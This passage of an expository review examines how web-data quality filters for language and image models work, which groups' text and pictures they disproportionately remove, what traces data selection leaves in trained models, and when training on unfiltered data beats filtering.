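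The three invented documents show how this can happen. The strict filter keeps only exam solutions, so a model trained on its output should predict that quarter of the reference set very well and the other three quarters badly. To check this explanation on real data, Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by score. As the filter tightened, the models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring one. The highest-scoring groups were also the most similar to ARC-Easy. Further training a larger model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy score, but the same amount of training on all of KnowledgePile did not.

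They also compared the filter with a method based on importance sampling, which is designed to reproduce the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on the data this method selected predicted OpenOrca better but had lower test scores than models trained on the filter's selection. The filter's higher scores evidently did not come from choosing text that resembled the trusted documents.

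Another of their experiments supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web pool, treated the result as a new and practically unlimited reference set, and filtered the pool again to match it. A model trained on the top 1% from this second round scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the new reference set. They conclude that filtered data can beat the reference set even when reference data is plentiful. But the new reference set was itself filtered web text, so the experiment shows only that stricter filtering helped. It did not compare filtered web pages with an equally large library of text that people had carefully chosen.

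Nait Saada and colleagues then proposed a definition of quality that does not depend on a reference set. One dataset is better than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second more accurately than a model trained on the second itself. This is possible because clean data can be easier to learn from. When they shuffled the words in some documents, collections with fewer shuffled documents were usually better by this definition. The classifier's scores did not rank pages consistently from worse to better. In one comparison, pages with middling scores were better training data, by the same definition, than either the bottom 30% or the top 5%, perhaps because the middle is more varied.

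This kind of selection can also cause a conditional shift, because the classifier scores pages using the same words that a language model learns to predict. Filtering can therefore change which word most often follows a given phrase, though the effect is smaller where the preceding text already shows what kind of page it is.

### The same content in Wikipedia's style

FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from ratings of educational value rather than from a reference set of trusted documents. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether the classifier responds to content or to style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation.

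The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Average scores from two similar NVIDIA classifiers rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. In a further test, the average FineWeb-Edu score rose in all 26 subject areas, which ranged from science to books and literature.

Even so, most documents stayed below the threshold of 3. The paper's abstract states that the FineWeb-Edu classifier would reverse its decision for about 7% of documents, but in the detailed results that figure, slightly over 7%, is for one of the NVIDIA classifiers. The figure for FineWeb-Edu is 6%, and for the other NVIDIA classifier it is 5%. These shares are sizeable because fewer than one in ten of FineWeb's tokens pass the filter.

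Part of the rise in scores is justified. Llama was instructed to award points for coherence and clear writing, and a rewritten page probably is easier to learn from than one full of advertising and broken sentences. The rewriting model may also have added or dropped information. Without a comparison with another tidy style, such as that of a good newspaper, one can't tell how much of the rise is due specifically to Wikipedia's style. The experiment does establish that someone who wants a page in the training data can improve its chances without improving the information it contains.

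Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked whether the problem began with the language model's ratings. Three master's students each rated 100 documents using the same instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a newer version of the model that Penedo and colleagues had used. On a scale from 0 to 5 with a threshold of 3, a gap that large would change many filtering decisions. However, the researchers had picked the documents whose classifier scores changed most when the text was reworded. These were probably among the hardest to rate consistently, so the gap could be much smaller for ordinary web pages.

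### Usefulness, resemblance and truth

"Quality" can mean that a text improves a model's test results, that it resembles a respected kind of writing, or that it is true. The evidence is strongest for the first meaning, since developers now choose their filters by that standard. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to an extreme by scoring web documents on their similarity to benchmark questions.

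Quality in this sense always depends on the test, so a developer's claim that such data is "high-quality" is incomplete without the names of the tests. When Raffel and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and e-books instead of C4, its score on one reading test nearly doubled, from 25.8% to 50.9%, because many of the test's passages came from fiction. News text helped most on a test about news. Nait Saada and colleagues likewise found no reference set that was best for every benchmark.

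GPT-3's classifier and CCNet's perplexity scores were designed to measure resemblance to a respected genre, and the rewriting experiment suggests that FineWeb-Edu's classifier partly measures it too. But FineWeb-Edu's classifier does not favour everything in an encyclopaedia. Penedo and colleagues compared models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu by their perplexity on different parts of Wikipedia. The educational filter improved perplexity from 12.7 to 9.9 on mathematics and logic, but worsened it from 13.7 to 19.0 on the arts and entertainment. The articles are written in much the same style, so their subject must matter too. Favouring certain subjects and styles also favours the people who write on those subjects or in those styles, which the next section examines.

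None of these filters checks whether a page is true. C4's rules test for punctuation and forbidden words, and GPT-3's classifier uses vocabulary. FineWeb-Edu's classifier processes at most 512 tokens at a time and was trained on ratings that gave no credit for accuracy. If the encyclopaedia article on taps told readers to turn the valve the wrong way, it would probably still pass, because its style and subject would be unchanged. The forum post might well be rejected even though its advice is right, because its tone is chatty.

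Filters could favour true statements indirectly. Wikipedia's editors correct errors, so pages that resemble its articles may be more reliable than average. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu answer more exam questions correctly, which may be because the kept pages are more accurate or only because they discuss school subjects more often. Researchers could test these explanations by checking a sample of factual claims from kept and rejected pages on the same subjects.

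## Whose writing and pictures the filters remove

A text filter that favours certain subjects and styles also favours certain people, even though its only input is the text. It may remove more of one group's writing than of other people's for either of two reasons. It may respond to a marker of the group itself, such as a dialect or the word "lesbian". Or the group's pages may more often be spam, very short notes or a genre such as song lyrics, which the filter would remove whoever wrote them. The group's share of the training set shrinks either way, but if the reason is spam, restoring the removed pages would mostly add spam to the training set.

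The clearest way to tell these apart would be to change only the dialect or the identity word in a text and score it again, much as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote pages in Wikipedia's style. Most audits of filters instead compare texts and pictures as they occur on the web, and some control for more of the other differences than others do.

### How a rare group becomes rarer

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases in which a group that is already rare in the unfiltered pool loses a larger fraction of its items than other groups do. Suppose 200 of 10,000 pictures show members of some group, and a filter keeps 15% of those pictures and 30% of the rest. That leaves 30 pictures of the group and 2,940 others, so the group's share falls from 2% to about 1%. A small group's share is multiplied by roughly the ratio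 of the two rates, which is one half here. Developers usually apply several filters in a row, and a second one with the same rates would cut the share to about 0.5%. A common group filtered at the same rates would also lose share, but a model would still have plenty of examples of it to learn from.

### Forbidden words

C4's makers filtered the dataset with a list of obscenities originally written to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list to identify the documents the list had removed, about 30 million out of 395 million. They sorted 100,000 of these into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

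Among words for identities, those for sexual orientations were most strongly associated with removal. In a small random sample, 22% of pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list therefore removed harmless pages about gay people, but most pages in the sample were the kind its users wanted to remove.

Dodge and colleagues also estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places they came from. The list removed 42% of the documents that the model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those it classed as White-aligned English. Each page was certainly removed because it contained a listed word, but it is much less certain that African Americans wrote the pages classed as African American English.

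Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, checked this by showing texts that the same model had picked out of C4 to three native speakers of African American English. The speakers found identifiable features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the model's confidence was 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those where it was over 90%. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne, so part of the 42% is probably spam. But the list also removed real dialect, since a separate program that detects grammatical constructions, such as "he running" without "is", showed that every one of them became less frequent after the list was applied.

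Deas and colleagues' counts show exclusion amplification in a real collection. Documents that the model classified as African American English made up 0.113% of the collection before the list was applied and 0.077% afterwards. The list removed 37% of them, compared with less than 8% of all documents.

Whether filtering removes a larger share of women or of men depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, searched samples of Common Crawl for names of people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database, and applied seven filters. C4's list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. The removal of pornography explains at least some of this difference, since the most common occupation among the removed Western women was pornographic actor, which was not among Western women's most common occupations before filtering.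 In contrast, a quality classifier with OpenWebText, an open copy of WebText, as its reference set removed 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of those of Western women, lowering the ratio of men to women from 3.8 to about 3.2. Because the classifier removes so much more text than the list, it would have the larger effect on a dataset that used both.

A related audit by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, reports how often C4's list flagged sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Among these, the list flagged 61% of sentences that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men. This suggests that flagged sentences about women more often contain sexual vocabulary, but 61% is not the share of all sentences about women that the list would remove. Two students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the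 filters flagged. That figure may be too high for flagged text in general, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

### School newspapers and language ideology

A classifier can exclude people more subtly than a list of forbidden words. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, researchers reconstructed GPT-3's filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School papers are useful because the researchers could match each school's address with census data on its neighbourhood.

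Across the 968 schools with sufficient data, articles scored higher if the school was large or public, or if its area was urban or had well-educated residents or expensive homes. Each effect was small. A doubling of local home values was associated with a one-percentage-point increase in the average score, as was a 17-point increase in the percentage of adults with a college degree. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

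The analysis estimates the effects of wealth, education and location with the others held constant, but it does not control for what the pupils wrote about, which strongly affects this classifier's scores. In 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than articles about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. If pupils in richer areas write more about national politics and less about food, that alone could produce the gap between schools.

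The researchers also compared the scores with other standards of good writing:

- **Accuracy:** Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites had the same distribution of scores.
- **Examiners' marks:** On 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, the question mattered far more than the mark. Answers about whether advertisements exaggerate scored very high, whereas answers about travelling in groups, which tend to include personal experiences, scored low.
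- **Literary prizes:** Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than fan fiction.

They argue from this that a filter carries a "language ideology", the sociolinguistic term for beliefs, often unspoken, about which ways of using language are correct or valuable. Examiners and prize juries have language ideologies too, so replacing one reference set with another would only change which ideology the filter carries. The researchers conclude that no collection of text is truly general-purpose.

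The argument is convincing but incomplete. A classifier's score does depend on which documents somebody chose to trust, but some preferences are easier to defend than others. A developer who wants a model to answer exam questions has a reason to favour science over restaurant reviews, but it is harder to justify marking down a repair tip because it addresses the reader as "you".

Deas and colleagues tested whether newer filters have similar biases. They ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on web texts that the dialect model had classified as African American English or White-aligned English, and 13 favoured the second group. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing, which suggests that relying on Wikipedia is not the main cause. The comparison has two weaknesses. The African American English texts were about a third shorter on average, and some filters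 favour long documents. The researchers also used only texts that the model had classified with at least 80% confidence, the range in which native speakers had recognised the dialect least often.

### What website owners say about themselves

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) learned about writers from the pages where website owners say who they are, where they live and what they do, rather than guessing from their dialect. The researchers collected 10.3 million sites with such a page, took one other page from each, and scored it with ten filters, six for quality and four that check whether a text is in English.

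A page's subject made a large difference to its score. A filter using GPT-3's mixture of reference texts placed 27% of pages from news and media sites in the top tenth, and 21% of pages from sites about homes in the bottom tenth. It placed 38% of news correspondents' pages in the top tenth and 33% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth. A classifier with only Wikipedia as its reference set favoured pages by sopranos and conductors, and gave low scores to pages by wedding planners and people who introduced themselves as "momma". All five of the quality filters that compare pages with a reference set gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations.

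The filters generally preferred individuals' sites to organisations', and nearly all still did when Lucy and colleagues compared sites on the same subject. The researchers had predicted the opposite because organisations can afford editors, but organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. Perhaps surprisingly, they also found no significant relation between a country's scores and its gross domestic product.

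Region mattered most for the filters that check for English. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. This is partly because 29% of the East Asian sites were about industrial equipment and similar products, which these filters score low. But when Lucy and colleagues held subject, length and type of owner constant, Asia still had the lowest scores of any region on all four English filters. They found two causes in the paragraphs that the filters had not recognised as English. Some were in English but full of foreign names, and others were in another language because the page offered a translation or mixed the two languages.

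This audit separates a group from the subjects it writes about better than the other audits do. It reveals little about race or gender, which site owners seldom mention, and it omits everyone whose site has no such page. It probably also understates the problem for multilingual pages, because every page had to pass a looser check for English before entering the study.

### Pictures that match their captions

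For pairs of pictures and captions, developers often use CLIP itself as the filter. The image-text match is the cosine similarity of CLIP's list of numbers for the picture, $u$, and its list for the caption, $v$:

$$\text{match}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The score is high when the two lists point in a similar direction. DataComp, a contest in filtering image data, provides a pool of 12.8 billion pairs called CommonPool. Its standard CLIP filter keeps the 30% with the highest scores, which for one version of CLIP means a score of at least 0.243. Such a filter can remove pairs whose captions are only filenames, but it would probably also score "Miso has claimed my chair" lower than "tabby cat on a wooden chair".

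Hong and colleagues audited this filter on a small version of the pool, with 12.8 million pairs. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample and passed 48% of the time. The overall pass rate was 30%, so captions in other languages passed about 20% of the time, and the English share rose to about 57%. CLIP was trained on English captions, so it is poor at scoring captions in other languages. Web addresses from non-Western countries also had lower pass rates. Among English captions alone, this gap was smaller but did not always disappear.

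Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. The researchers also ran Amazon's face-analysis software on about 11,000 images with a single face. Those it labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42% before the filter and by 64% after it. However, 61% of captions that mentioned a woman passed, twice the average for the pool, so the result depends on whether one identifies women from the pictures or from the captions.

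Exclusion amplification was not universal either. The researchers also grouped the faces by how closely CLIP's numbers for them resembled those for people who had stated their race. Two thirds of the faces fell into the White group, but faces in the much smaller Black group passed more often, and those in the Asian group passed least often.

This doesn't prove that the filter responds to the people in the pictures, because some groups may appear more often on websites that write careful captions, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the sites with the highest pass rates sell stock photographs, which supports this explanation, since sellers have to describe their pictures so that customers can find them. One could separate the two explanations by giving pictures of different people captions of the same form and comparing their scores.

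### Other languages, and the effect on models

Most of these audits concern filters from 2023 or earlier, partly because newer ones are harder to examine. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering only in general terms. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes extending English quality filters to other languages with machine-translated text and with models that represent text from many languages in the same numerical form. A Romanian page may then need to resemble pages that an English classifier rates highly to be kept.

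Filtering may still benefit speakers of Romanian. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports that a Llama 2 model trained further on Romanian web text did better on benchmarks with either of the two filters tested than with no filtering. But benchmark scores can improve even if a filter removes most writing about local food or village life, so the result doesn't show whose Romanian the model learned.

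The most direct evidence that models work less well for people whose data is filtered out comes from research on images. *No Filter* (2024) compares models trained only on images with English captions with models trained on images and captions from around the world. The English-only models did worse on four tests of geographically and culturally varied pictures. On one of these, Dollar Street, which contains photographs of household objects from homes with different incomes, they fell furthest behind on the poorer homes. They did better on ImageNet and COCO, whose pictures are mostly Western. A developer who chose a filter by its ImageNet score would therefore have chosen the English-only one, despite its worse results on the more varied pictures.

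This trade-off may be avoidable. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) reports that adding data with captions from other languages can improve results even on standard English-language vision tasks. Both studies are about which languages to include, so they don't measure the harm done by filtering on image-text match within one language.

The evidence is weaker for text. Dodge and colleagues predicted that models trained on C4 would do poorly on writing by and about the minorities whose pages the list removed, but they did not test this by training models with and without the list. Adding text does not always help the group either. The three native speakers recognised features of African American English in some C4 texts, but thought about half of those texts were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect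 in advertisements, and a model trained on more of those might only get better at the imitation.

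## What trained models take over from the selection

The third premise of the argument is that a learner picks up patterns created by the selection of its data along with patterns in the world. This can happen only if the selection leaves traces that the learner can detect. Torralba and Efros (2011) looked for such traces in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They trained a simple classifier to guess which of twelve picture collections an image came from, and it did much better than chance. They also found that models trained on one collection often did badly on another.

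### Guessing where a picture came from

Collections have since become far larger and more varied. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of them: YFCC, the 100 million Flickr photos mentioned in the first section; CC, 12 million captioned pictures from around the internet; and DataComp, a billion captioned pictures from Common Crawl. After training on a million images from each, a neural network identified the source of new images correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from a single collection. The network could memorise which training pictures belonged to which sample, but it did no better than guessing on new pictures.

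The network may have been detecting the effects of resizing. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that the collections contain pictures of different original sizes, and that resizing them all to one standard size leaves faint traces. They gave three trained classifiers 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures, each 100 pixels wide and high, a size common in DataComp. Each classifier assigned between 75% and 83% of the textures to DataComp. The researchers also subtracted a resized copy of each picture from the original and trained networks on the difference alone. Accuracy was between 88% and 89%, higher than on the pictures themselves. The difference images still contain fine outlines of objects, so this test doesn't completely isolate the effect of resizing.

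To measure differences in content, Saleknia and Sabokrou had a program sort the pictures into three groups by similarity, without any information about their source. The groups matched the three collections for only 47% of the pictures. The correctly grouped ones had recognisable themes: people, clothing and indoor scenes in CC, product photographs in DataComp, and landscapes, streets and vehicles in YFCC. This method probably understates the differences, because it groups pictures by whatever distinguishes them most and can miss consistent but less conspicuous differences between collections. Still, the result suggests that much of the 84.7% has nothing to do with what the pictures show. A model could learn the typical image size of a website, for example, without learning anything false about the objects in the images.

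Liu and He also used a self-supervised method to train a model on each of six collections, and measured each model's loss on all six. Every model had its lowest loss on the collection it was trained on. A model trained on the same total number of images, with a sixth from each collection, had the lowest average loss, at 1.87 compared with 1.91 for the best single-collection model.

### Guessing where a text came from

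Web text shows the same pattern. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) examined seven open datasets made from Common Crawl. Developers built three of them, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, in much the same way, by removing duplicates and applying handwritten rules. A small language model trained as a classifier still identified which of the three a text came from 74.8% of the time. When the choice was only between C4 and FineWeb, it was right 88% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% on 100 texts.

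Formatting accounts for a good part of this. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar features from C4 and FineWeb, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 87% to 72%. They also had a language model rewrite the texts. A classifier could still identify 83% of them after a light rewriting that kept the format, but only 66% after one that discouraged line breaks and lists. Some of the formatting is an unintended effect of software. For example, DCLM-Baseline, the collection that grew out of the DataComp-LM contest, often has a blank line between sentences because of the program that extracted its text from web pages. Vocabulary matters too, since a method that only counted words was right 63% of the time. Subjects also matter, since C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb contain much more advertising than the collections that went through a quality classifier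 or a similar filter.

Trained models reproduce these traces almost completely in the text they generate. Mansour and Heckel used three public models, each trained on a single collection (RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu), and had each generate text from a single starting token. A classifier trained only on the original web pages identified the right collection for 89.2% of the generated texts, compared with 89.8% of real web pages.

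They then did the same with a model trained on known proportions of seven sources, including Wikipedia, books and computer code. The share of its output that resembled each source was close to that source's share of the training data, although the classifier mistook some general web text for C4, which comes from the same crawl. This directly supports the third premise. When nothing in the prompt calls for a particular kind of text, a model writes each kind about as often as the people who assembled its data included it. These models had not gone through post-training, which changes what a model writes. The experiment also doesn't establish whether such a model can give true frequencies when asked.

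### How each model does on the other collections

To see whether the differences affect prediction, Mansour and Heckel trained a 160-million-parameter model on 3.2 billion tokens from each of the seven collections, and another on 3.2 billion tokens drawn equally from all seven. The table shows the perplexity of six of these models on unseen text, with test texts in rows and training data in columns. Lower perplexity is better, but only figures in the same row are comparable because some texts are harder to predict.

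| | C4 | FineWeb | RefinedWeb | DCLM-Baseline | FineWeb-Edu | Mixture of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 30.5 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 41.2 | 43.5 | 32.8 |
| FineWeb | 39.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 41.4 | 45.1 | 34.8 |
| RefinedWeb | 46.1 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 46.2 | 51.9 | 37.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 54.8 | 53.1 | 45.4 | 32.3 | 57.2 | 33.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 31.4 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 28.9 | 23.7 | 26.4 |
| WikiText-103 | 47.3 | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 45.4 | 42.7 |
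| Paloma | 55.9 | 54.3 | 47.6 | 42.2 | 66.3 | 41.2 |

Each model predicts its own collection best. The FineWeb-Edu model has the narrowest range. It does reasonably well on WikiText-103, a set of good Wikipedia articles, but it is the worst model on Paloma, a varied test that includes Twitter, Reddit, computer code and academic writing. The model trained on the mixture comes first on both outside tests. It also comes second on every collection, even though its training data contained only a seventh as much of each collection as the data of the model trained on that collection alone.

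Some of these gaps must come from formatting. A model that has never seen blank lines between sentences will predict DCLM-Baseline badly, whatever it has learned about the world. The models are also tiny by current standards, and a lopsided mix of inputs should do the most harm to a model too small to learn a separate rule for each kind of text. It is therefore unclear whether a larger model would suffer in the same way.

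### Training without a filter

The best evidence that it would not comes from Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They compared collections by the best result one could get from each, whatever the cost in computing:

$$L^*(D) = \min_{M,N}\ \ell\big(A(D, M, N)\big)$$

Here $A(D,M,N)$ is a model with $M$ parameters trained for $N$ steps on the collection $D$, and $\ell$ is its loss on test texts. A small, clean collection may give good results quickly and then improve them little with further training, while a large, messy one takes longer but reaches a lower loss. $L^*$ measures only the final loss for each collection.

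Using all of Common Crawl would have been too expensive, so the researchers drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from the 240-trillion-token pool of the DataComp-LM contest and applied five filters to it. A rule that a page must contain common English words such as "the" and "of" kept 50.4% of the sample, a rule against repetitive pages kept 45.3%, and a test for English kept 28.2%. The full set of RefinedWeb's rules kept 13%, and the complete DCLM-Baseline procedure, which adds a quality classifier, kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. The researchers trained models on each version for different lengths of time, repeating the data as needed. The study's models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. The test texts came from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of machine-written texts, so the test should, if anything, have favoured the filters.

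Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on data from any of the four looser filters, and Mohri and colleagues saw no sign that longer training would change this. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample overtook all five filters after enough training, and it did so sooner in larger models. The unfiltered sample went from being the worst choice on a small computing budget to the best on the largest.

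The unfiltered sample still did better when the researchers gave the DCLM-Baseline version 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb's rules had left, so the strictest filter did not lose only because it left so little text. The unfiltered sample contains every document that the filters kept from it, so the larger models must have learned something from the rejected documents, and those documents did not stop them from learning from the rest.

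### Random letters and shuffled words

To find out how bad a document has to be before it does harm, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the unfiltered sample. The first was random sequences of 10,000 invented words, each made of three to eight random letters. The second was additional web pages with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the original sample.

Both kinds of junk, random letters and shuffled pages, hurt the smallest model. As the models grew, the damage from random letters shrank to almost nothing, and a small amount even seemed to help slightly. Shuffled pages were useful. At 330 million parameters, the models trained on every mixture except the one with eight times as much junk overtook the model trained on the clean sample after about 11 billion tokens. A model can still learn from a shuffled page which words belong together. If someone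 scrambled the forum post about the dripping tap, "washer" and "valve" would still occur near "drip".

A model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage over one trained without them only on the first token of a document. After a few words, a model can distinguish ordinary prose from a scrambled page and predict accordingly. At the first word it has no context, so its prediction has to reflect the mix of both in the training data. The same thing happened when Mansour and Heckel gave their models a single token to continue.

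### Why a larger model can cope with junk

Mohri and colleagues explain the effect of size with a simplified model. Suppose the training data contain several kinds of text, each with its own rule for getting from an input to the right output, and suppose that inputs of different kinds never overlap. The model is a matrix of rank $r$, which means that it can hold at most $r$ independent rules. The smallest average error it can reach is

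$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

where $\rho$ is the number of independent rules in the data, and $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ measure how much error each rule saves, from the largest to the smallest. A rule saves more error if the kind of text it applies to is more common. The best model of rank $r$ holds the $r$ most valuable rules and gets everything else wrong.

Suppose the squared values are 5 for spam, 3 for forum advice and 2 for encyclopaedia articles. A model with room for two rules learns spam and forum advice, and its error on encyclopaedia articles adds 2 to the total. If a filter removed the spam, the model would learn the other two. A model with room for three rules learns all three, so the filter doesn't help. The choice between the ears rule and the fur rule for recognising cats, in the section on selection bias, was similar because that model also had too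 little room.

The formula assumes unlimited data and a matrix instead of a real language model, so it shows only that capacity could produce this pattern. Its most important assumption is that inputs of different kinds never overlap. If two kinds of text give different answers to the same question, adding capacity will not reconcile them.

### When junk consists of false statements

For this reason, Mohri and colleagues still expect false statements to do harm. A model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong capital, because nothing in the sentence marks it as junk. They describe when a filter helps in such cases by treating a model's answer to a question as a vote among similar training examples. Let $q$ be the share of those examples that give the right answer, and let the filter keep a fraction $a$ of the right ones and $b$ of the wrong ones. After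 filtering, the share of right answers is

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,b/a}$$

which is higher than $q$ only if $b$ is smaller than $a$. Suppose that 90% of web pages about a certain valve give the correct direction for closing it. A filter that keeps half of the correct pages and a fifth of the wrong ones raises the share to about 96%. A very strict filter that keeps 1% of the correct pages and 2% of the wrong ones, perhaps because the wrong ones have better prose, lowers it to 82%. The quality filters described earlier do not check facts, so a developer can't assume that $b$ is smaller than $a$.

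To see how common false statements are, the researchers searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether the pages supported or contradicted the correct answer. On average, between 2.0 and 5.9 pages supported it and fewer than 0.25 contradicted it. That is reassuring about astronomy and genetics, but the researchers deliberately chose subjects with rare keywords. Pages about vaccines or elections may well contradict the facts more often.

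### How far the result carries

The main comparison uses a sample that is tiny compared with the real crawl, so Mohri and colleagues repeated part of it with larger samples, using only RefinedWeb's rules as the filter. With a billion parameters, models trained on unfiltered text began to outperform those trained on filtered text after about one pass through a 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens, and ten through 10 billion. With 80 million parameters, models trained on unfiltered text did better on the smallest sample but never matched the others on the largest. Unfiltered text from a larger sample therefore requires a larger model as well as longer training to give better results than filtered text.

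The May 2026 paper extrapolated from these results in two ways, once by fixing the number of training tokens per parameter and once by allowing four passes through the data. By both methods, the whole 240-trillion-token pool would start to beat data filtered by RefinedWeb's rules at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. The paper estimates that the largest models used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, 2,000 times less, and cites a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030. The two methods agree closely, but they use the same measurements, and the full pool is 24,000 times as large as the biggest sample in the study. The date at which filters stop being useful is therefore much less certain than the direction of the trend.

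Loss was the main measure. Trends on three sets of everyday and school-science questions were similar but much noisier. The models had no post-training, which could amplify or hide small differences in the data. The crawl dates from before 2023, so it probably contained little text written by AI.

Filtering still helps with a more ordinary amount of training. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) trained German models on 100 billion tokens each. One model was trained on a single pass through a random sample of German web text. Another was trained on 3.6 passes through the roughly 5% of documents that the researchers' classifiers had rated as coherent, informative and educational. With 350 million parameters, the model trained on the selected pages averaged 39.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 34.4% for the other. The lead was slightly larger with a billion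 parameters. At the smaller size, it also held when the researchers doubled the training to about seven passes through the selected pages.

This seems to conflict with the finding that a model with a billion parameters doesn't need a filter, but the German pool contains hundreds of billions of tokens. If a model of that size needs ten passes through 10 billion tokens before a filter stops helping, one pass through part of a far larger pool would fall well short of that point. The German "random" sample was also cleaner than a raw crawl, since the makers of the original collection had already removed duplicates and the worst pages. Whether a filter improves a model thus depends on the documents, how much computing the developer can use, and how much filtered text is available.

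### Costs in coding, breadth and local knowledge

A filter can raise a model's average score and still leave it weaker at something the filter's designers did not test. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, compared DataComp-LM's quality classifier with a method that selects for variety. Their method turns each document into a list of numbers and scores it as

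$$\sum_i \frac{z_i^2}{f_i + \lambda}$$

where $z_i$ measures how strongly the document has feature $i$, $f_i$ measures how common that feature already is among the selected documents, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A document gets a high score for having features that the selection so far lacks.

The researchers selected 40% of a set of web pages with a quality classifier and, separately, 40% with a method that favors variety, then trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on each selection. Models trained on the classifier's selection averaged 50.2% on seven tests of language and common sense, against 48.9% for those trained on the varied selection. The varied selection led to better predictions of computer code, with an error of 2.56 bits per byte against 2.67. Adding a large amount of real code to both training sets narrowed the gap but didn't close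 it.

Ma and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as a collapse caused by quality filtering. A model trained on a random selection of the same web pages did worse than both, at 2.73 bits per byte. The quality filter therefore improved coding compared with random selection, but by less than a more varied selection would have. A developer who looked only at the language tests would not have noticed this missed gain.

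The German study shows a small trade-off of the same kind. When Aynetdinov and colleagues selected for educational quality instead of coherence alone, the score on easy science questions rose from 42.7% to 50.9%, but the score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 38.3% to 36.5%. Later, adding news articles to their strictest selection raised a larger model's scores on four of the six tests, including LAMBADA, and slightly lowered them on the two sets of science questions. That model also had somewhat more training, so the news articles may not account for all of the improvement.

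High-quality training text can't make up for subjects it doesn't cover. Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, translated FineWeb-Edu into Chinese and compared it with a Chinese collection made with the same kind of educational filter. Models trained on the translated text did worse on a Chinese exam benchmark than models trained on the text originally written in Chinese. Both collections counted as high-quality in their original languages, but pages written for English speakers cover less of the material on Chinese exams. In other experiments, filtering French, German and Chinese text improved models in those languages, so filtering itself was not the problem.

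### Toxic text and the ability to avoid it

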